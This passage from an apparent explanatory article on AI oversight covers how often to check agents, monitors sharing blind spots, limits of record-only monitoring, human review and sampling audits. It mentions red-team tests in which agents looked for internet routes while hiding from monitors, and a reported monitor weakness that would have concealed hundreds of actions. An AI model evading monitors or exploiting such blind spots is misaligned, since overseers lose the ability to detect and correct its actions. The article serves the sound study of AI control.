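steps, rounded down. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time at each step needs a check every 13 steps for a target of 50 percent, and every 2 steps for a target of 90 percent. With 99 percent reliability the intervals are 68 and 10 steps. Li and colleagues add that a check should also come before any action that can't be undone, however reliable the agent is.

Checking more often does not make up for checking poorly. For a task of 100 steps with checks 13 steps apart and a step reliability of 95 percent, Li and colleagues calculate a risk of at most 3.8 percent that an error survives a check, if the overseer corrects 99 percent of the faulty stretches it sees. If it corrects only 80 percent of them, the same formula gives 56 percent. Checking every 6 steps instead raises this figure slightly, to 60 percent, because errors that one check might have caught together now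 need separate checks. More frequent checks would still limit the damage by catching each error sooner, which the formula ignores.

The main objection to automated overseers is that they may share the faults of the systems they check. Suppose a monitor misses one fault in ten. Two monitors with independent mistakes would both miss only one in a hundred. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, the two together miss about one in nineteen, and adding more monitors of the same kind can never bring that below one in twenty. This is the same problem as the generic fault in aircraft computers, and AI companies could copy the aircraft designers' defence by using monitors from different developers. However, models trained on similar data may still fail in similar ways.

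Monitors can also share a blind spot because they rely on the same evidence. Li and colleagues prove that if an AI system keeps to its goal in one run and drifts from it in another, but both runs leave exactly the same record, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a checker has to search the literature. They call such a point of outside information an anchor. They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether it will keep its goal forever. That proof relies on specially constructed systems and reveals little about any particular model, but it is a reason to keep checking after release.

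Control theory treats the same problem as measurement error. A faster overseer gives the error less time to grow but does not make the measurement more accurate. A fault that the overseer can't see at all keeps growing while every check passes.

The September tests don't settle this question. OpenAI said its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is somewhat encouraging, but a more determined agent might use a route that isn't trivial. The weakness METR and Redwood reported would have concealed hundreds of actions. Red-team agents that share a blind spot with the monitors would also be less likely to find it.

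### What people still have to check

Adding a human overseer does not by itself fix a shared fault. Manheim and Homewood argue that an overseer must understand the system well enough to detect its failures and have time to exercise judgement. A person who just approves decisions the machine has already made adds only the appearance of oversight. Li and colleagues cite an older finding by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while giving them less practice. The amount of work to oversee is also growing. Google reports that AI now writes 75 percent of its new code, which engineers then approve.

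Some systems are too fast for any human judgement. Manheim and Homewood give the example of engine fuel injectors, which work automatically because their designers could state all the necessary limits in advance. Part of OpenAI's repair also relied on limits set in advance. A rule that research models may not reach the internet is easy to state, and a program can enforce it at any speed. "Do not mislead the people who will use your results" is much harder to define, so an automated overseer that enforces it must make judgements that somebody has to check.

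People can check an AI overseer without reviewing every decision. If a fault affects 1 percent of its decisions, a random sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example, whether the overseer makes ten thousand decisions a day or ten million. The human workload can stay the same as the AI systems speed up. But a fault that affects one decision in ten thousand requires a sample of about 30,000, and no sample is large enough if reviewers can't recognise the fault. Reviewers can also plant known faults and count how many the overseer catches, which gives them a measure that doesn't depend on the overseer's own record. The less the planted faults resemble real ones, the less reliable this measure is.
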